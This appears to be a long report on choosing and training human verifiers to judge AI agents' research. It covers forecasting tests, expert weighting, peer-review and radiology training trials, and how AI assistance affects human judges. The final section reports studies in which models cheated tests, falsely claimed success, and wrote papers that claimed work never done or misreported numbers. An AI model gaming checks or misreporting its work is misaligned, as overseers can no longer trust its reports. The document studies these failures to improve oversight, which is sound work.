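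| Tests | Minutes | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection, denominator neglect (two versions), numeracy, vocabulary and number series | 17 | 0.61 |
| The same, plus abstraction and matrix patterns | 38 | 0.67 |
| All | 103 | 0.70 |

These correlations are far higher than the 0.27 for intelligence tests among Good Judgment Project forecasters, probably in part because those forecasters were already a select group. They all had degrees, and Mellers and colleagues report that their average score on the cognitive reflection test was almost the same as that of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When everyone scores highly, the scores differ less and so predict less. Predicting statistics may also resemble a numeracy test more than predicting politics does.

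Alignment researchers are a select group too. If r is the correlation among the general public and u is the spread of researchers' scores as a fraction of the public's, the usual correction gives

correlation among researchers = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With r = 0.67 and u = 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.41. The true figure may be lower, because Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests distinguish better among weak forecasters than among strong ones. Such tests would be good for cutting a thousand applicants to a hundred but less useful for ranking ten experienced researchers.

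Cognitive tests also become less predictive as people gain experience. In the study by Mellers and colleagues, scores on a matrix test correlated with accuracy at 0.22 over the first 50 questions and 0.10 over the last 50. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, similarly found that traits are useful predictors when people have a short record, but past accuracy is a better predictor once the record is longer. A lab could use cognitive tests to decide whom to try out, then switch to verifiers' own records as soon as it has enough scored judgements.

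### Cooke's method

Roger Cooke's "classical model" uses known-answer items from the experts' own field to decide how much weight to give each expert. Engineers and governments use it for questions that existing data cannot settle, such as how fast ice sheets will melt. Each expert gives a range for every unknown quantity, usually with a 5% chance that the true value lies below it and a 5% chance that it lies above. Each expert also gives ranges for about ten quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn.

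The organisers then give each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as bad as the expert's if their ranges were right. Information measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off.

A simplified example shows how harsh this is. Two experts each give 90% ranges for ten quantities. One true value falls outside the first expert's ranges, and four fall outside the second's. If an expert's ranges were well calibrated, there would be a 65% chance of at least one miss but only a 1.3% chance of at least four. Even if the second expert's ranges are narrow enough to earn double the information score, the first expert gets about 25 times as much weight.

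As expected, the method does well on the questions used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies with 4 to 21 experts each, and on those questions the weighted panel beat a simple average in all but one study. The dispute is about how well the method does on other questions. The quantities that the experts were hired to estimate usually stay unknown, so researchers hold back some of the questions with known answers, set the weights with the rest, and test the weighted panel on the ones they held back.

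Clemen hid one item at a time and found that the weights beat a simple average in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) used the same approach on 40 studies and found no significant difference between the weights and a simple average.

Cooke replies that hiding one item at a time is biased against his method. Hiding an item always shifts weight towards whoever did badly on it. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well and deserve equal weight, so the panel's probability of tails is 50%. If one of the tails is hidden, the first expert seems to have done better on the other nine tosses and gets four times the second's weight. The panel's probability of tails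 then drops to 32%, even though the hidden toss was a tail. Hiding a head has the same effect in reverse.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using about four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split of that size. The weighted panel did better than the simple average in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. But its advantage was much smaller than on the questions that had set the weights. The weighted panel's ranges were about twice as informative as the simple average's, but its statistical accuracy was somewhat worse. Cooke invented the method, and he and Colson chose the one-fifth split. When results are averaged over splits of every size, the weighted panel does better in 23 of the 33 studies, which is still more than chance would be likely to produce.

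The weights probably help in most panels, mainly by making the answers sharper. They help more when at least one expert on the panel is very well calibrated. In a few studies they made the results worse. Ten known-answer items is also a small number for telling experts apart.

For hard-to-supervise tasks, the more serious problem is that these tests only show that experts who do well on some known-answer items also do well on others. A lab would need to assume that the same experts do better on questions with no known answer, such as whether a test would catch a scheming model, and it can't check that assumption by splitting the items.

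### Superforecasters and specialists on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) and domain experts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the average individual did not beat a rule that extended current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

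The two groups differed on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
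| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the true outcomes two and a half times as much probability, although they too were surprised. This is weak evidence that a lab should prefer specialists to people with good forecasting records on questions about AI, because the four outcomes amount to little more than one event. All of them depended on whether language models would improve quickly, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on all four.

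The AI experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters only because specialists are more optimistic about the technologies they study. The climate experts also expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did.

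Participants in the tournament also made forecasts about the distant future, which can't be scored in time to be useful. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether people who had been more accurate on the 38 resolved questions leaned towards either view, and found correlations close to zero. An overall assessment of whether a model is safe to deploy is more like these long-run estimates than like a forecast of next year's benchmark scores. A lab could not have used a good short-run record to decide which of two such assessments to believe.

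### From forecasting to judging research

None of the studies described here measured whether these tests correlate with skill at judging research. People who resist denominator neglect may plausibly make better verifiers, but this is a guess. The nearest evidence in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review is about forecasts of medical research and covers only credentials. Doctors who had worked on a clinical trial were no better than outsiders at predicting whether the treatment would work. The h-index, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work, had a correlation with accuracy of 0 in one study and 0.15 in another.

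Forecasting skill probably helps most with appraising proposals, because that involves predicting whether a method will work. Someone who habitually asks how often similar methods have worked should have an advantage, at least where a record exists. A feel for probability should also help people see that a three-point gain on a small benchmark may be noise.

Error detection is further from what these tests measure. A forecaster receives a clear question and has to estimate a probability, while a verifier has to work out what to ask. A person could pass every test of base rates and never think to look at a file name. Most verifiers also need enough technical knowledge to follow the work, but the tournaments deliberately used questions an informed outsider could answer.

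A lab has more reason to copy the procedure than the tests. The Good Judgment Project needed about nine months to collect 100 or so scored questions, because it had to wait for events such as elections and wars to play out. Anthropic's agents could train and score a model in under an hour. A lab could therefore ask every candidate verifier for 100 forecasts about such experiments, score them within days, and check whether the top scorers also do best on the next 100.

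## Training people to find errors and assess research

Testing candidates helps a lab only if enough good ones apply, and otherwise the lab has to train people. Calibration training won't be enough, because it mostly changes how confident people are, not what they notice. The most direct evidence on whether people can learn to notice errors comes from medical journals that tried to train their reviewers.

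### Planted errors at the BMJ

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published papers, which reported randomised trials of ways to organise medical work. They also removed the authors' names and changed the titles. They randomly assigned about 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package based on the same material, or no training. The training covered what editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial.

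Everyone reviewed one paper before the training. Reviewers who kept taking part received a second paper two to three months after the training and a third about six months after the second. Two researchers who did not know which group each reviewer was in counted the major errors that each review identified.

| Major errors found, out of 9 | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
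| First paper, before training | about 2.6 | about 2.6 | about 2.6 |
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

On the second paper, reviewers who had used the training package found one more major error than untrained reviewers, but still missed nearly two thirds of the major errors. They were also more likely to recommend rejection (92% against 76%), which was the right recommendation for such a flawed paper.

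Schroter and colleagues conclude that the benefit of training was no longer apparent on the third paper, where the differences were not statistically significant after adjustment. However, about 60% of the original advantage remained. The gap narrowed because the untrained reviewers improved more, perhaps through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to spot. The trained reviewers also found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, so the narrower gap doesn't show that they forgot what they had learned.

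A later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), looked at which errors people found. Biased randomisation was the error found most often in all three papers. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. One plausible reason is that anyone trained to appraise trials knows to check the randomisation, while fewer checklists include problems with context. If so, human verifiers may learn the standard flaws of machine learning papers fairly easily and still overlook a file name that reveals that a task is a test.

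The number of errors a reviewer reports can understate what the reviewer knows. In an earlier *BMJ* experiment, the journal sent 300 reviewers a paper with eight planted errors, and none found more than five. One reviewer later wrote to *Times Higher Education* that their review had listed three fatal flaws and offered a closer look if the editors wanted one. Someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. But this can't explain why the reviewers in the later trial who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than the others.

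A more serious limitation is that all three test papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have made the right recommendation every time. The scoring also did not penalize false criticisms. The trained reviewers did find more real errors, but they may also have become harsher.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of an agent's 100 papers are unsound, and training raises the share of unsound papers that a verifier rejects from 76% to 92%. The verifier then catches about three more unsound papers. But if training also raises the share of sound papers the verifier rejects from 10% to 25%, the lab loses 12 more sound ones. The *BMJ* trial could not have detected such a rise in wrongful rejections.

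### Workshops, feedback and mentors

Other trials measured the quality of reviews instead of counting errors. Most took place at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, the journal in Callaham and Tercier's study, and used its editors' five-point ratings.

*Effect of structured workshop training on subsequent performance of journal peer reviewers* (Callaham and Schriger, 2002) tested a four-hour workshop in which participants discussed the flaws in a sample manuscript they had reviewed in advance, as well as each other's reviews. All 25 attendees in the first study thought the workshop would improve their reviews. Over the next two years, the ratings of their reviews rose by 0.10 points, compared with 0.11 for similar reviewers who had not attended. A second workshop attracted only 12 people despite repeated emails and telephone calls. Most of them scored better on a test at the end of the workshop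 than at the start, but their later reviews did not improve either. *Effect of attendance at a training session on peer reviewer quality* also reports no effect from a four-hour workshop.

A lab should therefore be wary of judging a course by participants' opinions of it or by a test given the same afternoon. In the *BMJ* trial, too, more than 80% of trained reviewers expected to improve.

Written feedback from editors also did not clearly improve peer reviews. Callaham, Knopp and Gallagher (2002) reported two randomised trials in *Effect of written feedback by editors on quality of reviews*. Reviewers who received feedback did worse than the control group in both trials, but chance could explain the differences. In the first, poor reviewers received brief comments, and the ratings of their reviews fell by 0.13 points while the control group's rose by 0.16. In the second, average reviewers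 received longer and more supportive comments, and their ratings rose by 0.06, compared with 0.12 in the control group.

The most ambitious attempt paired new reviewers with mentors. Houry, Green and Callaham (2012), in *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, randomly assigned every new reviewer at a journal over four years to either mentoring or the usual written materials. The mentors were among the journal's best reviewers. For each of a newcomer's first three reviews, a mentor reviewed the same manuscript, and the two were supposed to discuss it by email or telephone. In their later reviews, mentored reviewers averaged 3.5 for quality and the others averaged 3.4.

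With only 46 reviewers, the true effect could have been anything from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 0.6. The mentoring was also light, since newcomers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times across all three reviews.

These trials are weaker evidence against training than their number suggests, because ratings may be a poor measure of error-finding. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers given the self-taught package found 47% more major errors than untrained reviewers, but their reviews were rated only 0.29 points higher on a five-point scale. Schroter and colleagues had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.4 would not matter to an editor. The feedback trials were designed to detect differences of 0.5 or a full point, so they could easily have missed a rating gain as small as the one in the *BMJ* trial.

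### The evidence as a whole

Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023) reviews ten randomised trials, eight with journal reviewers and two with grant reviewers. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, also grades how certain each finding is. The main results were:

| Training | What the trials measured | Difference from comparison group (95% interval) | Certainty |
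|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed reminders to use a checklist | Share of checklist items that papers reported adequately | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) | Moderate |
| Workshop or self-taught package | Major errors found, out of 9 | 0.55 (0.20 to 0.90) | Low |
| Training in five smaller trials | Change in rated quality, in standard deviations | −0.15 (−0.39 to 0.10) | Low |
| Video course for grant reviewers | Agreement, in points | 0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | Very low |
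| Individual feedback on scoring | Change in agreement, in points | 0.18 (−0.14 to 0.50) | Low |

Cochrane concludes overall that training may lead to little or no improvement, but its estimate for errors is clearly above zero. That estimate comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers and nine errors. The averages behind it (3.25 and 2.7) closely match those for the *BMJ*'s third paper, where the benefit had supposedly disappeared. Combining the two trained groups probably revealed a difference too small to be significant for either group alone.

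In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) describe a trial of the video course, which public health professors watched before scoring descriptions of proposals. The researchers report that it improved both accuracy and agreement, but Cochrane is unsure whether it affected agreement at all. Accuracy means choosing the score that the rating scale prescribes for a description. A lab could use such a video to get verifiers to apply a scale in the same way, but that wouldn't help them recognise which research will hold up.

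### Practice with known answers

A workshop lasts a few hours and usually covers one or two manuscripts. Reviewers then return to work where nobody tells them what they missed, and weeks may pass before their next review. Houry and colleagues suggest that learning to review takes extensive coaching, prompt feedback and an early chance to practise, none of which most journals provide. They call this explanation unproven, but it fits the conditions under which people develop reliable intuition.

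Mammography offers a way to test the explanation. Radiologists look at breast X-rays from women without symptoms and decide whom to recall for further tests. Biopsies and years of follow-up show who had cancer, so trainers can collect old cases with known outcomes. A radiologist can read dozens of these cases in one sitting and learn whether each woman had cancer.

For *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation* (2014), Geller, Bogart and colleagues tested radiologists on 109 cases to see which findings they commonly missed or misread. They then chose 40 new training cases with similar findings, including 18 cancers. One group worked through the cases alone on a DVD. For each case, the radiologist made a judgment, marked the most suspicious spot, immediately learned whether the answer was right, and then saw the image again with the finding marked and explained.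 Another group worked through the same cases in an eight-hour seminar with two experts. A control group received only a report on its first test results. In total, 102 radiologists completed the final test, usually three to nine months after the training.

| Before → after | DVD | Seminar | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found lesions that experts would follow up | 52% → 63% | 51% → 61% | 54% → 61% |
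| Found cancers | 66% → 70% | 62% → 66% | 66% → 66% |
| Correctly did not recall women without cancer | 66% → 68% | 69% → 69% | 64% → 68% |

After adjustment for the first test, the DVD group improved more than the control group at finding lesions that experts would follow up, though the difference was barely significant. A larger share of its recalls were also correct, whether judged by expert opinion or by actual cancer. The seminar group had no significant gain and became more likely than the control group to recall healthy women. These results are weak evidence that the DVD works better than the seminar, because only 25 people took the seminar and the raw gains in finding lesions were similar.

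These results support practice with known answers, but they do not confirm that it works better than the reviewers' training did. On lesions, the DVD group gained about 4 percentage points over the control group. On the *BMJ*'s third paper, reviewers with the self-taught package found 0.66 more errors out of nine, or about 7 percentage points. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and Geller's control group may have learned something from its own report. Still, the usual view that reviewer training fails and radiology training works seems to arise partly because the two fields define success differently.

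#### What goes into the practice set

People also seem to learn whatever the set of cases rewards. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021), 25 Vietnamese radiologists read 60 cases that concentrated on star-shaped masses, a type of cancer that radiologists in Vietnam often missed. They were shown their mistakes and then read 60 different cases. They found 20.6% more of the star-shaped masses, but their specificity (the share of normal cases they correctly passed) fell by 18.5%. Their ability to separate cancer cases from normal ones, measured across all levels of caution, fell by 5.4%, although their score on a measure that gives credit for marking the right spot rose by 11%. So they probably learned to find these masses and also became more willing to suspect cancer in general. The size of either effect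 is uncertain because the second set was harder and there was no control group.

The British breast screening programme requires all its readers to take test sets. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) describes an optional set meant to reduce false alarms, which focuses on features that do not need a recall. The recall rate fell among 317 readers who took ordinary test sets before and after the optional one.

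If a lab trained verifiers only on papers with planted errors, they would probably find more errors of the kinds they had practised on, but they would also distrust more sound work. Including sound papers that look suspicious should reduce that distrust and would let the lab measure false alarms.

#### From the test to the clinic

Better scores on practice cases matter only if people also do better in their ordinary work. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* (Qenam, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared the screening records of 41 Australian readers from the two years before and the two years after the year they took their first test set. The median detection rate rose from 55.2 to 61.6 cancers per 10,000 women, but the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

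Qenam and colleagues also compared the 28 readers whose detection rate rose with the 13 whose rate fell. The improvers had started with lower rates, so part of their gain may be regression to the mean. The improvers also found more cancers on the test set but cleared fewer normal cases, which may partly reflect a greater willingness to call a case suspicious. Earlier studies by the same team compared readers who took test sets with colleagues who did not, and only those who took them and read at least 2,000 cases a year improved. If that holds for research, practice cases would supplement a verifier's regular work but could not replace it.

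The wider literature is positive but weak. *Utility of Supplemental Training to Improve Radiologist Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (Geertse, Paap and colleagues, 2019) found 18 studies of extra training, 17 of which reported some improvement. But one better outcome in one subgroup was enough to count as improvement, and many studies had few participants and no control group. *Look how far we have come* reports that 83% of radiologists who regularly used the Australian test sets improved, as did every trainee. However, people who keep using a training tool may also be working on their skills in other ways, which could explain some of the improvement.

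Research is harder to turn into practice cases than mammograms are, because experts may disagree about whether a planted flaw invalidates a paper, whereas a tumour is either present or absent. This kind of practice works best for clear-cut errors, such as test data leaking into the training data, and a lab can create as many of those as it needs.

### Teaching research taste

There is plenty of advice on how to learn research taste but almost no measurements. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who has mentored many newcomers to alignment, compares taste to a neural network that needs a lot of training data. Researchers get little of it because feedback on a choice of project is slow. To learn more from each result, Nanda suggests writing down a prediction first and then working out why it was wrong. He also suggests finding quicker sources of feedback.

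A mentor is the main such source. Suppose a new researcher has tried a training method once, and a model's sycophancy score has improved by three points. The next step could be to repeat the run with other random seeds or to try the method on a larger model. Nanda's advice, applied to this choice, gives the following exercise:

1. The researcher writes down both options, then predicts which one the mentor will recommend and why. In this case, the prediction is the larger model, because a result there would be more impressive.
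2. The researcher asks the mentor, who recommends repeating the run, since three points could be noise.
3. The researcher restates the mentor's reasoning in their own words and asks what is missing. They repeat this until the mentor accepts the summary.
4. The researcher records the disagreement in a log. When the repeated runs finish, they note what happened and whether luck, poor execution or a bad decision explains any failure.

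The exercise gives feedback in minutes and can be repeated several times a week. But until the last step, it only teaches the researcher to predict the mentor. If mentors agree as little as the researchers in TASTE did, someone could learn to predict one mentor perfectly and do little better than chance at predicting another. The last step trains the researcher for accuracy by comparing the prediction with the result.

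Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a similar exercise in which newcomers list research ideas and ask an experienced researcher to rate them. This exercise covers choosing problems, where real results take longest to arrive, so it depends even more on the researcher's taste.

People can practice without a mentor by reading papers. Nanda suggests predicting a paper's methods, results and limitations before looking at them. Papers contain real outcomes, but they are a biased sample because researchers publish their successes more often than their failures. A reader who always predicted success would usually be right. An AI agent's complete record of attempts would be better material because it includes the ideas that failed.

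Apprenticeships combine these methods over a longer period. MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program give newcomers several months of research under experienced alignment researchers. Many participants go on to do good work, but the programmes select promising people, so this does not show how much the mentoring contributed. A fair test would compare participants with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place, or assign some places by lottery, and would measure judgement as well as publications.

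The closest controlled evidence is Houry's mentoring trial, but the mentoring consisted of a few emails or calls, which is very different from months of working together. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that good judges automatically pass on their judgement.

### The view that taste is talent

Some people doubt that such training can do much, because they think good taste is mostly innate. They could cite the trials of mentoring, feedback and workshops, which changed very little. In the Good Judgment Project, too, the best forecasters tended to stay ahead, and training accounted for only a small part of the differences between people.

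The trials rule out the strongest version of this view, that people cannot learn to judge better, at least for some kinds of judgement. A package sent by post helped the *BMJ*'s reviewers find more errors, and a single lecture helped Stone and Opel's students tell artistic periods apart. Some of what people call taste must also come from patterns in past results, since Wen's model learned from them to pick the better of two research ideas, though this does not prove that people can do the same.

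The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version of this claim, that people differ a great deal in how good they can become. No trial described here could test that, because the training lasted about a day or consisted of a few conversations. Group averages also don't show whether poor judges catch up. In Trieu's study, radiologists with less than two years' experience went from finding 38% of star-shaped masses to finding 53%, while their more experienced colleagues went from 65% to 69%. This suggests that poor judges might catch up, but the beginners may have improved more because they had more to learn about mammograms, whatever their talent.

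There is little evidence on whether the ability to choose good research problems comes from talent or learning. Nanda thinks talent plays an important role but people mostly learn taste. He has watched many researchers develop, but nobody recorded how those researchers would have judged the same problems before and after. A lab could begin to separate talent from learning on quicker tasks by giving every new verifier the same series of practice cases and recording how well they do at the start and how fast they improve.

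## Judging work written by AI or with AI help

The trials of reviewer training measured how well people judge research by other people, and that skill may only partly carry over to judging research by AI agents. One reason for doubt is that in Si's study, reviewers' scores fell much further for AI ideas than for human ones after researchers had carried out the ideas.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in agents' work will be harder to catch than human errors, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

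1. Developers train agents to win human approval, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not make, so reviewers do not look for them.
3. Agents share training data and often the same underlying model, so many of their papers can be wrong in the same way.
4. Agents produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each piece.
5. So selecting and training judges carefully will help, but probably not enough.

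They add that future agents may rely on arguments no human can follow, but nobody can test that yet.

### Errors that training leaves behind

Training AI agents on reviewers' approval can make the remaining errors harder to catch. In a hypothetical example, a set of papers contains 100 obvious errors and 100 hidden ones, and a reviewer catches 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hidden ones. The reviewer finds 90 errors and misses 110. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and none of the hidden ones. In the next set of papers, the reviewer finds 18 errors and misses 92.

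The work has improved, but the reviewer finds 80% fewer errors than before and misses only 16% fewer. A lab that counted the errors its verifiers reported would think its agents had improved far more than they had.

So the premise about approval does not imply that agents' work gets worse. It would get worse only if training added hidden errors, for instance by rewarding persuasive but wrong arguments. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen on hard-to-supervise tasks. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks as evidence that models already present unfinished work as finished. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

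How easily a reviewer can catch problems in AI-written work depends on what the reviewer looks at. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. They also set the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted all 15, and an AI judge checked the resulting 135 papers against the scientists' conditions and the agents' own code and logs. None of the papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 the reported numbers did not match the records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not done.

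Someone who read only the paper would probably have missed most of these faults. Journal and conference reviewers usually read only the paper, so even an experienced reviewer may not be used to opening the logs. However, the results do not show that training for approval made the errors harder to see, since a merely careless agent would make the same ones.

The check was also strict, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. Of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 11 passed, while none of Claude Opus 4.8's did, which suggests that newer agents are more careful. But the judge also ran on GPT-6 Astra, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes that model makes.

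### What the original authors criticised

Lee and colleagues also asked authors to read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers. Each author received three follow-ups, each by a different model, without knowing which model had written which. The authors answered three questions about each follow-up, and Lee and colleagues split the answers into separate criticisms. They then checked whether the judge's list of conditions covered each criticism and, if so, whether the judge had reached the same verdict.

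| What the author assessed | Criticisms | Covered by the conditions | Judge agreed, where covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 75% | 64% |

No paper met the scientists' standard, so a judge that rejected everything would probably have matched the perfect score in the top row. On quality and impact, the judge reproduced only about half of the authors' criticisms (35 of 73).

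Most of the criticisms that the judge missed or got wrong required subjective evaluation. One author complained that the papers told no story and did "not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings." Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had confidently rated the same discussion as substantive because it compared the method with many earlier ones. The author acknowledged the comparisons but could not see from them why the method took the form it did.

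*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which two researchers each graded an AI agent's attempt to answer a question they had already studied for a machine learning paper that was not yet public. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each attempt. Both researchers rejected the agent's work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other pointed out that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could. The researchers also criticised hand-picked test cases, small datasets and dense, heavily hedged writing. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but mild bias is unlikely to explain scores this low.

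Most of these faults are familiar, which counts against the premise that agents make strange mistakes. An experienced reviewer of human papers would recognise a small dataset or an unjustified generalisation. But the authors could list only the mistakes they noticed, so nobody knows how many stranger ones they missed.

Reviewers of human research learn to distrust exciting positive results, because researchers have reasons to oversell. Negative results can also be unreliable. The agents in this study started with ambitious ideas, dropped them after small, weak tests, and wrote up the failures as findings. A verifier who reads such a paper needs to ask whether the abandoned idea had a fair test.

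Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more compelling. In Lee's study, all 15 papers by the same model failed the integrity check, but that check covered many more items, including records the agent had to keep, and the papers were in other sciences. Two papers are too few to show which result is more typical.

People who know AI well can also be wrong about where agents fail. Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation or policy. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents resolved every technical problem except one software bug. A verifier with the same expectations might have spent much of the review checking that the code ran, when the real problems were the choice of data and the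 decision to stop exploring.

### People and models make different mistakes

The most direct evidence on whether AI systems share errors comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which compares people and models on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, and whether a statement about a culture was true. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements. For each question, three people answered without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

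Without help, people got 62.5% of the questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 65.3%. To see how much the two could gain from each other, Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

- opportunity = share of questions that people get right and the model gets wrong
- risk = share of questions that the model gets right and people get wrong

Someone who always knew whether to trust their own answer or Sonnet's would have been right on 78.0% of questions. That figure is Sonnet's accuracy plus the opportunity, which was 12.7%. The risk was 15.5%.

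Two models would gain less from each other than a person and a model would. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and models. People also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall. Even models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions, which supports the premise about shared errors. Copies of a single model probably share more of their errors.

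The best reply is that shared errors are easier to fix. Once a verifier notices that one agent's file name gave away a test, the lab can search every other project for the same mistake. This would not work if each project had a different mistake. But someone still has to notice the mistake the first time, and another AI system is less likely than a person to do so.

### When the AI helps the judge

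Verifiers will often use AI tools themselves. Shi and colleagues tested two forms of AI help. In one, Sonnet gave up to three candidate answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the person.

| Change in human accuracy | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
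|---|---|---|
| Where the model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Where the model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. The opportunity to correct them fell from 12.7% to about 7% with Sonnet's help, and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini's.

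A small example shows how help can make a verifier more accurate and less useful. Suppose an AI checker assesses 100 papers and is right about 70 of them. A verifier assesses the same papers, either alone or after seeing the checker's answers:

| | Alone | After seeing the checker's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right about the 30 papers the checker gets wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Right about the 70 papers the checker gets right | 56 | 65 |
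| Verifier's accuracy | 68% | 71% |
| Opportunity | 12% | 6% |
| Best the two could do together | 82% | 76% |

With the tool, the verifier's own score rises by three points, but the verifier makes only half of the corrections that justified having a person check the papers. A lab that tracked only the score would keep the tool.

In the actual study, raters saw Sonnet's candidate answers in random order without confidence ratings, so they were not simply deferring to the answer it ranked highest. Even so, in a dataset on deception, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than chance. Either Sonnet's explanations were persuasive, or people and the model tended to make the same mistakes.

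The losses included judgements that matter for safety. People approved 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans for a household robot without help, 18.8% with Sonnet's candidates, and 15.1% with Gemini's smaller questions.

A lab could try to recover the lost corrections by working out when to trust the person over the model. Shi and colleagues tried this in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person alone and the model alone. The models' stated confidence and the raters' agreement with each other only moderately predicted who was right.

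Nothing in the study's records shows that help was assigned at random, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. The raters were also Prolific crowd workers, paid $15 for a session of about an hour, rather than researchers. An alignment researcher would know more and might reject bad suggestions more often, but the questions would also be harder, which makes a plausible suggestion difficult to dismiss. The drop may be a different size in a lab, but a lab has no good reason to assume that its own verifiers would avoid it.

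People can also trust a tool too little, as Sieck and Arkes found when their participants ignored an equation that was more accurate than they were. A good design has to prevent both too much trust and too little. In a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. Another option is to have people record their own judgement before they see any advice.

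### More papers than people can read

The premise about volume is the easiest to check. Lee's agents took about 14 hours per paper on average, and Kirgis and colleagues report that a thorough expert review takes days. If a review takes two days, one agent working around the clock would produce enough papers to occupy more than three full-time reviewers.

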